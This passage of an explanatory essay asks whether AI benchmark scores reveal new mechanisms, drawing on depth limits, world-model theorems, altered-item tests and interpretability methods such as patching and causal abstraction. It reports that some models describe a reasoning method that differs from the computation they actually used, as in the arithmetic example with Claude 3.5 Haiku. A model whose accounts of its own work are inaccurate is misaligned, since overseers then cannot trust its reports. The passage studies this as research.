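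No test can include lists of every length, and on lists of limited length a fixed number of layers may be enough. A network can combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, instead of following the instructions one at a time. This takes 7 rounds for 128 instructions and 20 for a million. A transformer with 100 layers could therefore have enough depth for any list a tester is likely to write, if training led it to such a method. Results from He and colleagues suggest that small networks also process more than one instruction per layer, since doubling the layers almost quadrupled the number of instructions they could track. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their limits apply only to sufficiently long inputs and that a transformer may solve short cases of a hard problem.

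The limit for the cups also depends on the unproven assumption that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class that contains the cups problem and everything in TC⁰. He and colleagues describe the best possible accuracy of a shallow circuit on the cups as known, but if the two classes were the same, such a circuit could solve the problem perfectly. Most specialists would be surprised if they were. The claim that these circuits can't solve linear equations depends on a similar assumption, that TC⁰ does not contain every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time.

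A tester also has to know that the model took no hidden steps. Companies often conceal their models' reasoning, so a short visible answer may follow thousands of tokens the tester never sees.

Most systems with record scores reason at length before they answer, and for them the theory gives little support to premise (3). A transformer with suitable weights and enough written steps can solve any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, so a high score on such a problem does not require a new architecture. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find those weights, so a defender of premise (3) could still argue that ordinary training would never have produced the score. The depth limits cannot support that argument, because it is about training.

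Poor results without written reasoning are also hard to interpret. A study by He and colleagues replaced the reasoning of four open models with filler and made them answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and one model lost 82 points on a harder competition test. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, since the model could still find the sentence that stated the answer.

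These drops show that the models depend on their reasoning, but not that the problems are too deep to solve in one pass. He and colleagues gave the cup problem to Qwen3 models in words. Without their reasoning, the models scored at most 3%, even on problems with only four instructions, which a tiny network can solve. They did equally badly on related problems that a shallow circuit can solve. Training had not taught the models to solve these problems in one pass.

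### Choices that reveal a world model

Roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent machines do not need an internal model of their surroundings, because the world is its own best model. The "good regulator" theorem of 1970 had supposedly shown the opposite, that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that, under this theorem, a controller would count as a model even if it always did the same thing. They proved a more informative theorem, which starts from how well an agent performs.

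#### What the theorem assumes

The agent acts in an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′ with a fixed probability *P*. The agent sees its current state and can reach any state from any other. A world model here is a set of estimates of *P*, one for each combination of state, action and next state.

A goal is a list of things to bring about in order, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such lists. Its depth, *n*, is the length of the longest list. Regret measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent, and δ is the limit on it. If the best agent would have an 80% chance of achieving a goal, an agent with δ = 0.1 has at least a 72% chance. The theorem assumes that the agent stays within this limit on every goal up to depth *n*, though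 the proof uses only a small selection of them.

#### How the model comes out of the choices

Suppose a robot pushes a door that opens 70% of the time and closes again afterwards. A researcher gives the robot a goal it can achieve in either of two ways: press button A and then have the door open at most *r* times in ten pushes, or press button B and then have it open more than *r* times. The robot cannot influence how often the door opens, so its best choice is the button for the more likely outcome.

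With *r* = 6, the probability of at most six openings is 35%, so a perfect robot presses B. With *r* = 7, the probability of at most seven is 62%, so it presses A. A perfect robot switches at exactly this point only if the door opens between roughly 65% and 74% of the time, so the researcher has learned roughly how often the door opens from the robot's choices alone. More pushes would narrow the range. The researcher can reconstruct the whole environment by repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state.

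An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less exact. Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.25 when *n* = 10 and 0.075 when *n* = 100. Greater depth can make up for poor performance. If an agent with δ = 0.9 succeeds at least a tenth as often as the best agent at every depth up to 1,000, the error is still at most about 0.07.

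The bound is much less informative about rare events. If an event happens 1% of the time, then with *n* = 100 and δ = 0.1 the bound allows an error of up to about 1.5 percentage points. This is larger than the event's probability, so the agent does not have to know that the event can happen.

Richens and colleagues also tried a version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The reconstructed probabilities were still accurate on average, and more accurate for agents that could handle deeper goals. So the method may work under weaker conditions than the theorem requires, at least in very small environments.

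#### Short-sighted agents and single goals

The theorem has an exception for agents that pursue only goals they must achieve with their next action. Such an agent has to know which action is more likely to work, but not how likely, so its choices need not reveal the probabilities. It will choose the first of two actions whether their chances of working are 90% and 60% or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can extract even a rough estimate of the probabilities that holds for every such agent.

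An agent that looks far ahead but has only one goal can also leave much of its environment out of its model. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) studies agents that are optimal for a single reward and notes that their choices do not contain full information about the environment. This makes the theorem hard to apply to benchmark scores. To use it on ARC-AGI-3, testers would have to give the agent many other goals in each game, including pointless ones like the bets on the door, and compare its success rates with the best possible rates.

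No realistic agent can meet the theorem's condition at every depth, because small shortfalls multiply. An agent that does 99% as well as possible on each of 300 independent steps does only about 5% as well on the whole sequence. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for suboptimal agents that always make the same choice in a given state. For any regret limit below 1, such an agent will exceed the limit on some sufficiently deep goal.

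Their solution is to test the agent's knowledge of one transition at a time. If the agent does well on *n*-step goals that depend only on that transition, and δ is below 0.5, the error is at most

1 / (2(*n* + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δ*P*(1 − *P*) / (1 − 2δ).

With *P* = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and *n* = 100, this error bound is about 0.04, half what the original theorem allows. The agent can still be completely wrong about parts of the environment that it does not need for its goals. The procedure that certifies a transition also takes the true probability as an input, so it can confirm that an agent is right about something the researchers already know. That is less useful when they do not understand the environment.

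#### Agents that cannot see everything

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) extends the theorem to agents that cannot fully see their environment and agents that choose partly at random, provided their regret, δ, is below 0.5. An agent with a regret of 0.5 could choose between the two options by tossing a coin, so its choices would reveal nothing.

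The extension holds even for an agent that sees nothing, because the goals have no time limit. A blind door robot could wander at random and would eventually push the door ten times. The goal concerns what really happens, so the robot can achieve it without ever finding out that it has. Its only important decision is which button to press first, and for that it has to know how often the door opens.

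If the goals instead concerned what the agent observes, a blind agent could be optimal without knowing anything about its environment. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if agents had to achieve their goals quickly. The extension therefore may not apply to robots and software agents, which usually have deadlines and have to notice when they have finished.

#### Whether the agent uses the model

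Richens and colleagues show that the environment's probabilities are statistically identifiable from the agent's choices, meaning that only one set of probabilities fits those choices, within the error bound. They also say that this does not prove that the agent uses a world model, for instance to plan.

The door robot could instead follow a stored list. For ten pushes, it would press A whenever *r* is 7 or more, and for twenty pushes, whenever *r* is 14 or more. Anyone who has the list can work out that the door opens about 70% of the time, but nothing in the robot predicts what the next push will do. The researcher's procedure produces a prediction from the robot's choices.

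The counting argument makes it unlikely that an agent in a large environment stores a separate instruction for each goal. According to Cifuentes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so an agent that tried to handle all of them this way would soon run out of space. It would have to use something the goals have in common, and the probabilities are an obvious candidate. But it could store them in many forms, and the theorem does not distinguish between an agent that simulates the future and one that applies a learned rule of thumb to each type of goal.

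The agent also need not hold the full model at any one moment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that theorems of this kind reconstruct the model by giving the agent different tasks and comparing what it does. While pursuing one goal, the agent may need only the small part of the model that matters for that goal. The paper therefore examines what an agent has to keep in memory when nobody tells it which task or environment it is in.

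Part of the dispute is over what "world model" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that people use the term for everything from video generators to learned simulators, and that even a set of rules for choosing actions can be seen as containing a world model. The theorem shows that a sufficiently versatile agent has a world model in this broad sense. Researchers have to look inside the agent, as they did with Othello-GPT, to find out whether it has one in the narrower sense of an internal model that it uses to predict the effects of its actions.

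Even a world model in the narrow sense would not have to be a new mechanism, since Deep Blue used an exact model of the rules of chess for every move it considered.

### Where the human baseline comes in

None of these arguments uses human scores. The counting argument compares the number of possible questions with the size of the network, so 300 correct sums are equally good evidence whether people would get 200 or all 300 right. The depth argument compares the length of a problem with the number of layers, and the world-model theorem compares the agent with the best possible agent. Fairly good performance on hundreds of different goals, even if worse than people's, can therefore show more about a system's internals than beating every person at a single game.

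## Behavioural tests that tell mechanisms apart

Researchers can use behaviour as evidence about a mechanism even when they can't look inside the system. They have to name at least two mechanisms that could produce the behaviour, then find a situation in which those mechanisms would lead to different answers. Psychologists have long studied animals and babies this way, because they cannot explain how they think.

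### Clever Hans

Clever Hans was a horse in Germany that seemed to do arithmetic, read clocks and name composers, answering by tapping a hoof. Observers first suspected that his trainer was signalling the answers. But Hans also performed when the trainer was away, and an official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found the real explanation in 1907, as Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*.

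Sending the trainer away was a sensible control, but it tested only whether Hans depended on his trainer. Without him, Hans could still have succeeded either by working out the answers or by reading them from whoever was asking. Pfungst therefore had people ask questions whose answers they did not know, and also prevented Hans from seeing the questioner's face. Hans failed under both conditions, though a horse that could calculate should have succeeded. He had learned to stop tapping when the questioner's expression changed slightly. Pfungst gave these signs himself even when he tried not to.

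Using both conditions made the result more convincing. Hans might have failed when he couldn't see the questioner because the obstruction upset him, but that can't explain why he also failed when he could see a questioner who didn't know the answer.

Researchers can only control for explanations they have thought of. Mitchell describes a 2007 study in which infants preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill to one that pushed it down. The researchers had ruled out several simpler explanations, such as a preference for upward movement. In 2012 another group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. When the climber bounced in both kinds of scene, the infants had no preference. The original study's lead author replied that the new scenes might have obscured the climber's goal. In 2024 a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant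 preference.

### How strongly a result favours one mechanism

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one mechanism over another. It is the probability of the result under the first mechanism divided by its probability under the second. When a score is equally likely under both, the ratio is 1.

Suppose a model scores 90% on a benchmark, either because it applies a general rule or because it recalls similar questions. A researcher alters the questions so that the same rule still works but the wording and details are unfamiliar. She expects a model that applies the rule to get 90% of the altered questions right, and a model that relies on recall to get 40%. If the model answers 9 out of 10 correctly, the likelihood ratio is

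(0.9/0.4)⁹ × (0.1/0.6) ≈ 246.

Other results would count very differently:

| Correct out of 10 | Explanation favoured | Strength |
|---:|---|---:|
| 9 | Rule | 246 to 1 |
| 8 | Rule | 18 to 1 |
| 7 | Rule | 1.4 to 1 |
| 6 | Recall | 10 to 1 |
| 5 | Recall | 135 to 1 |

Seven correct answers would give the researcher almost no evidence for either recall or the rule. Even if she had initially thought recall ten times as likely as the rule, nine correct answers would bring the odds to about 25 to 1 in favour of the rule.

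The calculation assumes that the questions are independent. If they are so similar that a model will get either all or none of them right, ten correct answers count as one, and the ratio is only 2.25. The ratio also depends on the researcher's predictions. If she had expected a model that relies on recall to get 60% right, nine correct answers would favour the rule by less than 10 to 1. The ratio also compares only the two explanations she has named. A model using a shortcut that works on both the original and the altered questions would also be expected to get 90% right.

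### Altered puzzles in 2023 and 2024

If *abcd* changes to *abce*, what should *ijkl* change to? Most people answer *ijkm*. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 outscored the average of 57 students on most types of these letter-string puzzles. They concluded that it had developed the ability to reason by analogy. Sceptics suggested that GPT-3 relied on similar material in its training data, such as ordinary alphabetical sequences. Hodel and West, in *Response* (2023), tested this with a shuffled alphabet and larger steps between letters, and GPT-3 did worse.

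Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger comparison with people. They moved 2 to 20 letters of the alphabet to new positions, or replaced the letters with symbols, and always showed the solver the new alphabet. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75% across all alphabets, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about equally well with each alphabet, while the models' scores fell when the alphabet was unfamiliar. On harder puzzles the contrast was smaller, partly because people also did badly.

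The second test used a task on which GPT-4 had outscored people. Each puzzle was a three-by-three grid of digits with one cell missing, and the solver had to complete the pattern. When the missing cell was in the bottom right corner, GPT-4 scored 81% and people 72%. When it was in a random position, GPT-4 fell to 48% while people scored 77%. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to GPT-4's scores or people's. GPT-4 could identify where the gap was, so it had not simply misunderstood the layout. It may have done better when the last cell was missing because a language model writes text in order, and the last cell is then the next item in the text.

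In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) offered another explanation for the results with shuffled alphabets. Solving these puzzles requires finding a letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models were known to be bad at counting. GPT-4's errors might therefore have come from miscounting rather than from a failure to reason by analogy. When Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write and run code, it used the code to look up positions and did about as well as people.

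Some of the improvement in their experiment may have come from written reasoning rather than from the counting. GPT-4 usually reasoned in writing when it had code, but the prompt without code told it to give only its answer. Lewis and Mitchell had also found that the models could usually name the next or previous letter in an unfamiliar alphabet, which is all that some of the simplest puzzles require.

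Still, counting could reasonably explain part of the difficulty, especially when the puzzle skips letters. Webb and colleagues also found that 46% of GPT-4's errors followed a valid but less abstract rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data. A lower score on altered items is therefore evidence of recall only if the alteration added no other difficulty.

### Altered items in newer models

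These experiments tested models that mostly had to answer immediately. Later models often reason at length before answering, but some still do much worse when a familiar question changes. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares riddles that need a trick answer with altered versions that do not. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 91.1% on the original riddles to 43.5% on the altered ones, GPT-4.1's from 93.5% to 46.6% and DeepSeek V3.1's from 84.4% to 38.0%.

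The type of error makes this result more informative. If the alterations had only made the questions harder, the models could have failed in many ways, but a model that recognizes the style of a riddle and automatically looks for a trick should keep finding tricks that are not there. GPT-5.4 did this in about 68% of its attempts at the altered riddles. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model tested that did not make this error often, so the error was not a limitation of all current models. The estimates are rather imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 31% to 57% for GPT-5.4's accuracy on the altered riddles.

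Mitchell's group tried a simpler alteration on the ARC puzzles. Language models usually receive the coloured grids as arrays of digits, where each digit stands for a colour. The choice of digits is arbitrary, so replacing them with symbols such as "?" and "@" should not matter to a solver that has understood the puzzle. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, report these scores for GPT-5.2 in two runs on the public tasks:

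| Benchmark | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---:|---:|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2%, 80.8% | 63.2%, 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5%, 23.5% | 16.8%, 13.5% |

Beger and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the model had adapted to the usual digits during training. That is plausible, but the model may also process rows of punctuation less reliably than rows of digits. Testing it on a third set of arbitrary codes, such as letters, would help separate these explanations. The model kept most of its ARC-AGI-1 score after the change, so familiarity with the digits cannot fully explain that score.

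Altered items can also show which step of a task goes wrong. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) gives another letter-string example, using small open models. One puzzle replaces the first of three letters with the letter before it in the alphabet and keeps the other two. After two examples, a Gemma model always got the last letter right but got the changed letter right only 23.6% of the time, so its problem was with finding the preceding letter rather than with copying. The paper also traces the computation inside the networks, which behavioural tests cannot do.

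### Right answers from unintended rules

Mitchell's group asked people and models to state the rule for simplified ARC puzzles from ConceptARC. This set has 480 puzzles, 30 for each of 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had one attempt at each puzzle. The data on people came from an earlier online study.

On ConceptARC, o3's best score was 77.1% when it received the puzzles as digits, while people scored 73% when they saw them as pictures. o3 therefore scored slightly higher than people, but only when a single attempt was allowed. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports a human score of 91% on the same benchmark, apparently because people were allowed more than one attempt.

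The researchers sorted the stated rules by hand into those that captured the intended concept, those that fit the examples in some unintended way, and those that did not fit the examples. The table shows the results when the models received digits as input and could use Python. The last four columns are percentages of the correct answers.

| Solver | Correct answers | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
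|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

People stated the intended rule 91.1% of the time, but this figure leaves out rules that the researchers could not classify, such as unclear or missing ones. If all the unclassified answers had come from unintended rules, people would have done hardly better than o3. That is unlikely, because few of the rules that people stated clearly were unintended, but the true difference between people and o3 could be smaller than the difference between the published percentages.

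One puzzle shows a row of colours, and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to take the colours that appeared least often, sort them by code number and choose the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer. The two rules could give different answers on a new row with different colours, which would be a Clever Hans test of whether Claude used the code numbers.

In another puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead proposed removing the first two shapes after sorting them by size and then by code number. Both rules fitted the examples, but the test grid distinguished them, and Gemini's answer to the test was wrong.

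People saw pictures without code numbers, so they could not have used rules like these. They might have taken similar shortcuts if they had been given the digits, but nobody has tested this. Although o3 scored higher than people, more than a quarter of its correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, which is what matters for premise (2).

#### Whether the stated rule produced the answer

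A model might work out an answer in one way and describe another. Beger and colleagues checked whether the rule a model stated matched the grid it produced, even when the grid was wrong. The two matched in 98.1% of cases for o3, 94.5% for Gemini and 92.4% for Claude. This rules out explanations unrelated to the answers. The requested format put the rule before the grid, so the rule could influence the grid as the model wrote it.

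But the models had reasoned before they wrote the rule, and they may have found the answer first and then described it. A matching rule would also be easy to write if several procedures led to the same grid. Researchers comparing explanations with a network's internal steps have sometimes found that the two differ.

The rule a model states can also change from one run to the next. When the researchers ran o3 three times on 48 puzzles, its answers were all right or all wrong on 81% of the puzzles, but its rules fell into the same category all three times on only 54%. Some of this variation may come from how the researchers classified the rules, since two of them agreed on a classification about 85% of the time.

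The evidence is stronger when a model's stated theory predicts a later mistake. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions. According to its reasoning, clicking teleported the active character. This was wrong, but the level was easy enough to finish anyway. The next level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus kept clicking on targets to fill them and never recovered. A benchmark with only the first level would have counted the run as a success, and the score would have given no sign that Opus had misunderstood the game.

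### Instructions that go against familiar patterns

Altered items can also provide evidence that a model has understood something. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) tested the claim that language models only reproduce surface patterns, such as which words or symbols tend to occur together. The researchers described made-up languages to five models without giving sample sentences. To follow the descriptions, the models had to produce text that would be very unlikely in ordinary writing.

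A model might produce strange text just because the prompt contains strange text. To test this, the researchers listed rare pairs of letters in two prompts. One asked for an ordinary English story despite the list, while the other described the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. If the models were only echoing the prompt, the rare pairs should have been about equally common in both kinds of story. In GPT-4o's stories, the median share of rare pairs was 0.2% in the English version and 57% in the new language. Llama, the only model that hadn't been further trained to follow instructions, showed no reliable difference.

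The hardest task was translating between two made-up systems. The model had to preserve tense, possession and family relationships, but the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. The median similarity to the answer key, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.65 for Qwen3 with written reasoning and 0.06 for GPT-4o. Two open models, Llama and OLMo, scored zero. Qwen3 sometimes translated perfectly, which it could hardly have done by echoing the prompt or stringing together familiar phrases.

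The study is good evidence against an explanation based only on surface patterns, but a critic of language models can accept that they learn some abstract patterns and still doubt that they reason well. Zimmerman and colleagues acknowledge that success on these tasks does not identify the mechanism behind it. The results also do not support conclusion (4). GPT-4o came out in 2024, so if it could already follow abstract instructions, that ability would not be new in a later model with a record score.

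### What shared errors can show

Two systems with the same score can fail on different questions. Error consistency measures whether they tend to be right and wrong on the same ones, after allowing for the agreement that their accuracies would produce by chance. If their accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the expected agreement is

*e* = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

If they are both right or both wrong on a proportion *o* of the questions, their error consistency is

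κ = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

A κ of 1 means two systems fail on exactly the same questions, and 0 means they agree only as often as expected by chance. Suppose each system gets 90 out of 100 questions right, so *e*, the agreement expected by chance, is 0.82. If they share all ten errors, κ is 1. If they share five, they agree on 90 questions and κ is 0.44. If they share only one, κ is 0.

The measure, κ, becomes less useful when one system is much more accurate than the other. Suppose a model gets 99 questions out of 100 right and a person gets 80. Even if the person also makes the model's only error, κ is just 0.08. A low value for a system far above the human baseline may therefore reflect its accuracy rather than an unusual mechanism. A high value can also mislead, since very different systems may fail on the same blurred photographs because those are hard.

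#### Findings from 2020 to 2023

In 2020 Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann used this measure to compare people with image-recognition networks. The networks agreed with people only slightly more than chance predicted, but they agreed strongly with one another, even when their designs differed. This suggests that a network can differ from people while still resembling earlier networks, and conclusion (4) is often about differences from earlier networks. A larger 2021 study by Geirhos and others found that higher accuracy did not always make networks less humanlike. Some networks trained on far more images made errors more like people's, though a gap remained.

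In 2022 Thomas Fel, Thomas Serre and others compared the parts of an image that people and 84 networks relied on to recognize objects. They found that the more accurate networks tended to match people less closely. For example, a network might recognize more objects by learning to use small details of texture, while relying less on the features that people notice.

People usually spend longer reading a word they did not expect, so a language model's probability for each word can help predict reading times. In 2023 Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler reported that larger models, which predicted text better, predicted reading times worse. They suggested that larger models had memorized more of their training text and therefore assigned some words, such as names, a much higher probability than human readers would.

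#### Findings from 2025 and 2026

On ConceptARC, o3 and people had similar total scores but different strengths. With Python, o3 scored 80% on puzzles about counting, where people scored 61%. On puzzles about removing stray marks from a picture, o3 scored 46.7% and people scored 89%. Beger and colleagues found no significant correlation between how hard each concept was for people and how hard it was for the models.

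This is still weak evidence that o3 reasons differently. Counting puzzles often have small answer grids, while mark-removal puzzles require reproducing most of a large picture. A model equally good at inferring both kinds of rule might still make more mistakes in the larger grid. Comparing the stated rules avoids part of this problem, because a rule can be right even when the grid is wrong.

*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) compares people with small language models on code deliberately made hard to read. The most accurate model, a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, scored above the human baseline. Across tasks, its accuracy correlated with people's at 0.37, compared with 0.47 for the less accurate Phi-4 Mini. So the model with the highest score was not the best predictor of what people find difficult. But the difference between the correlations is modest, and results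 from small models may not apply to the largest ones.

The study also limited how many tokens the models could write. The DeepSeek model's advantage over people disappeared when the limit was low, which shows that its score depended on having enough tokens to reason in writing. Outsiders can run this behavioural ablation on any model whose output length they can control. Written reasoning was already familiar, so this result, like the low error consistency of image networks, is not evidence of a new mechanism.

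A single error can sometimes reveal more than a correlation. In one linguistics puzzle, the solver has to match place names in the Georgian alphabet with their equivalents in English letters. *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o gave the expected answer "Sakartvelo" for one of the names, but OpenAI's o1 answered "Georgia". The letters spell Sakartvelo, the country's name in Georgian, so o1 must have used knowledge the puzzle did not supply. The error doesn't show that o1 failed to work out the alphabet. It got the rest of the puzzle right, so it may have decoded the letters first and then translated the name.

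Errors can also distinguish models whose scores are almost the same. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 scored 0.43% and 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize found that Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but kept considering others. In a game based on reflection, GPT-5.5 noticed the mirror effect and then compared the game with Tetris, Frogger and Pong. This difference between the models is only suggestive, because GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the standard test and ARC Prize had to obtain it with a different setup.

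## What interpretability must show to support a claim about mechanism

Two networks can give the same answer to every question a researcher asks and still use different mechanisms, as the clock and pizza networks do. To tell the mechanisms apart, the researcher has to measure or change the networks' internal activity. The methods for doing this, from weakest to strongest, are probes, ablation, patching and causal abstraction.

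### Four tests on one network

Suppose a small network always adds pairs of two-digit numbers correctly. A researcher suspects that it uses the school method of adding the last digits, carrying one if they total ten or more, and then adding the tens. This method requires a carry for 36 + 59, where the last digits total 15, but not for 21 + 42. If the network uses this method, some part of it has to keep track of the carry.

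A researcher first trains a probe to tell from one layer's activity whether a sum has a carry. If the probe is right on 98% of new sums, the information is present in that layer. But digits such as 6 and 9 already determine that there is a carry, so a flexible enough probe could work it out from activity that records only the digits. Training the same kind of probe on a network with random weights shows how accurate it can be without anything the network has learned. Even if the probe does much better on the trained network, that doesn't show that the network uses the information.

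Suppose a probe can read from a network's activity whether the last digits of two numbers produce a carry. To find out whether the network needs this information to add the numbers, a researcher can remove the part of the activity that the probe reads. Of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, 45 produce a carry, so a network that lost only this carry would get 55% of sums right, and every wrong answer would be ten too low. That pattern would be good evidence that the network uses the information. A fall in accuracy alone shows only that the part matters, because later layers may also fail when they receive activity unlike any in training. If accuracy does not fall, another part may hold a copy of the information.

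Patching means copying activity from one run of the network into another. The researcher runs 36 + 59, saves the activity of the part she is studying, and puts it into the same part while the network works on 21 + 42. The new answer depends on what the part carries:

| What the part carries | Answer to 21 + 42 after the swap |
|---|---:|
| Nothing that affects the answer | 63 |
| Only the carry | 73 |
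| Only the last digit of the answer | 65 |
| The last digit and the carry | 75 |
| The whole answer | 95 |

An answer of 73 would be strong evidence that the part holds the carry, because 73 is wrong for both sums and is exactly what a misplaced carry would produce. Researchers relied on similar evidence when they edited Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board.

Causal abstraction tests a whole algorithm. The researcher writes the school method as a short program with one variable for the last digit, one for the carry and one for the tens. She also needs a map that assigns each variable to some part of the network. Then she makes the same swap in the network and in the program and checks whether

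network(*b*, part taken from *s*) = program(*b*, variable taken from *s*),

where *b* is the sum in progress and *s* is the sum that supplies the replacement. She can also combine swaps. If 21 + 42 receives its carry from 36 + 59 and its last digit from 13 + 24, the program gives 77, and the network should too. The usual measure of success is the share of swaps on which the two agree.

This measure needs its own baseline. Two random sums have the same carry status about half the time (0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505), and swapping the carry within those pairs should change nothing if the network works like the program. A part of the network with no effect would therefore match the program on about half of the carry swaps. Counting only the swaps that should change the answer is more informative.

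If the network agreed with the program on nearly all of those, the researcher could reasonably say that it uses the school method. She still would not know how it computes that 6 and 9 produce a carry. The network could look this up in a small table or use something like the clock algorithm.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. For 36 + 59, they found two paths working in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer, and the other uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that it ends in 5. The model combines the two to get 95.

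The method works because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the rough path narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, it can only be 95. Neither path has to carry a one, but the rough path has to use more than the tens digits, because a number in the thirties plus a number in the fifties can come to anything from 80 to 98, which includes both 85 and 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, then add the tens. The school method also gives 95, so comparing the description with the answer would not have revealed that the model used a different method. Beger and colleagues' check on the ARC puzzles has the same weakness.

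Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model's explanation of arithmetic differs from its method because it could learn to explain by imitating human-written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing sums internally. If so, a fluent and correct explanation is weak evidence about mechanism, because a model can learn to give one without any access to its own computation. Steps that a model writes before answering are better evidence, because a written carry may contribute to the answer.

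*Circuit Tracing*, which describes the tracing method, explains that researchers follow the steps in a "replacement model", built by swapping some of the network's components for more interpretable ones trained to imitate them. A path through this model is therefore a hypothesis about the real network, and researchers have to test it by changing the real network's activity.

A patching experiment could distinguish the two methods. The researcher runs the network on 36 + 53, which is 89, and copies whatever represents the size of that answer into the run for 20 + 41, which is 61, leaving the last digit unchanged. If the network uses the two-path method, the answer should become 91, the number ending in 1 that is closest to 89. If it uses the school method, the tens digit becomes 8, so the answer should be 81.

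### When several explanations pass the same tests

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether tests like these lead to a single explanation. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They tried two common strategies. One is to find the part of the network that computes the function and then interpret it. The other is to start from an algorithm and search for where it fits in the network.

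Neither strategy could identify a unique mechanism. Several sub-networks could each reproduce the whole network's behaviour, and a single sub-network could have several interpretations. More than one algorithm could pass the causal tests on the same network, and one algorithm could fit in several places.

Two different explanations of a network can predict the same results in an experiment. Suppose a network has two inputs and should switch on when exactly one of them is on. Its internal unit A is on when at least one input is on, and its internal unit B is on when both are. The output is on when A is on and B is off. One researcher concludes that the network computes "either, but not both". Another treats A and B together as a count of the active inputs, and concludes that the network checks whether the count is odd. If they copy the values of both units from one run into another, their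 explanations predict the same output every time.

Copying only one unit can distinguish the two explanations. If B's value comes from a run with both inputs on and A's from a run with neither on, the network is in a state that no input produces. The "either, but not both" explanation still correctly predicts that the output is off. The counting explanation makes no prediction, because no count of active inputs corresponds to "both on but not even one on". How many explanations researchers can rule out therefore depends partly on which interventions they try.

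These two explanations may describe one mechanism in different words. That is harder to argue when two explanations place the same step in different parts of the network, since at most one may be right about where the step happens.

It is unclear how far the result extends to large models, because nobody can list all the candidate explanations for a network that size. A large network has to handle far more inputs, which could rule out many explanations, but it also has far more places where an algorithm could seem to fit.

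Méloux and colleagues mention the pragmatic reply that an explanation need only predict what the network does or help people control it. An engineer who wants to stop a model from making a certain error can accept this standard, because any explanation that leads to a successful fix will do. The standard does much less to support conclusion (4), that the model contains a new mechanism, because a familiar mechanism might pass the same tests.

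### When any algorithm can be made to fit

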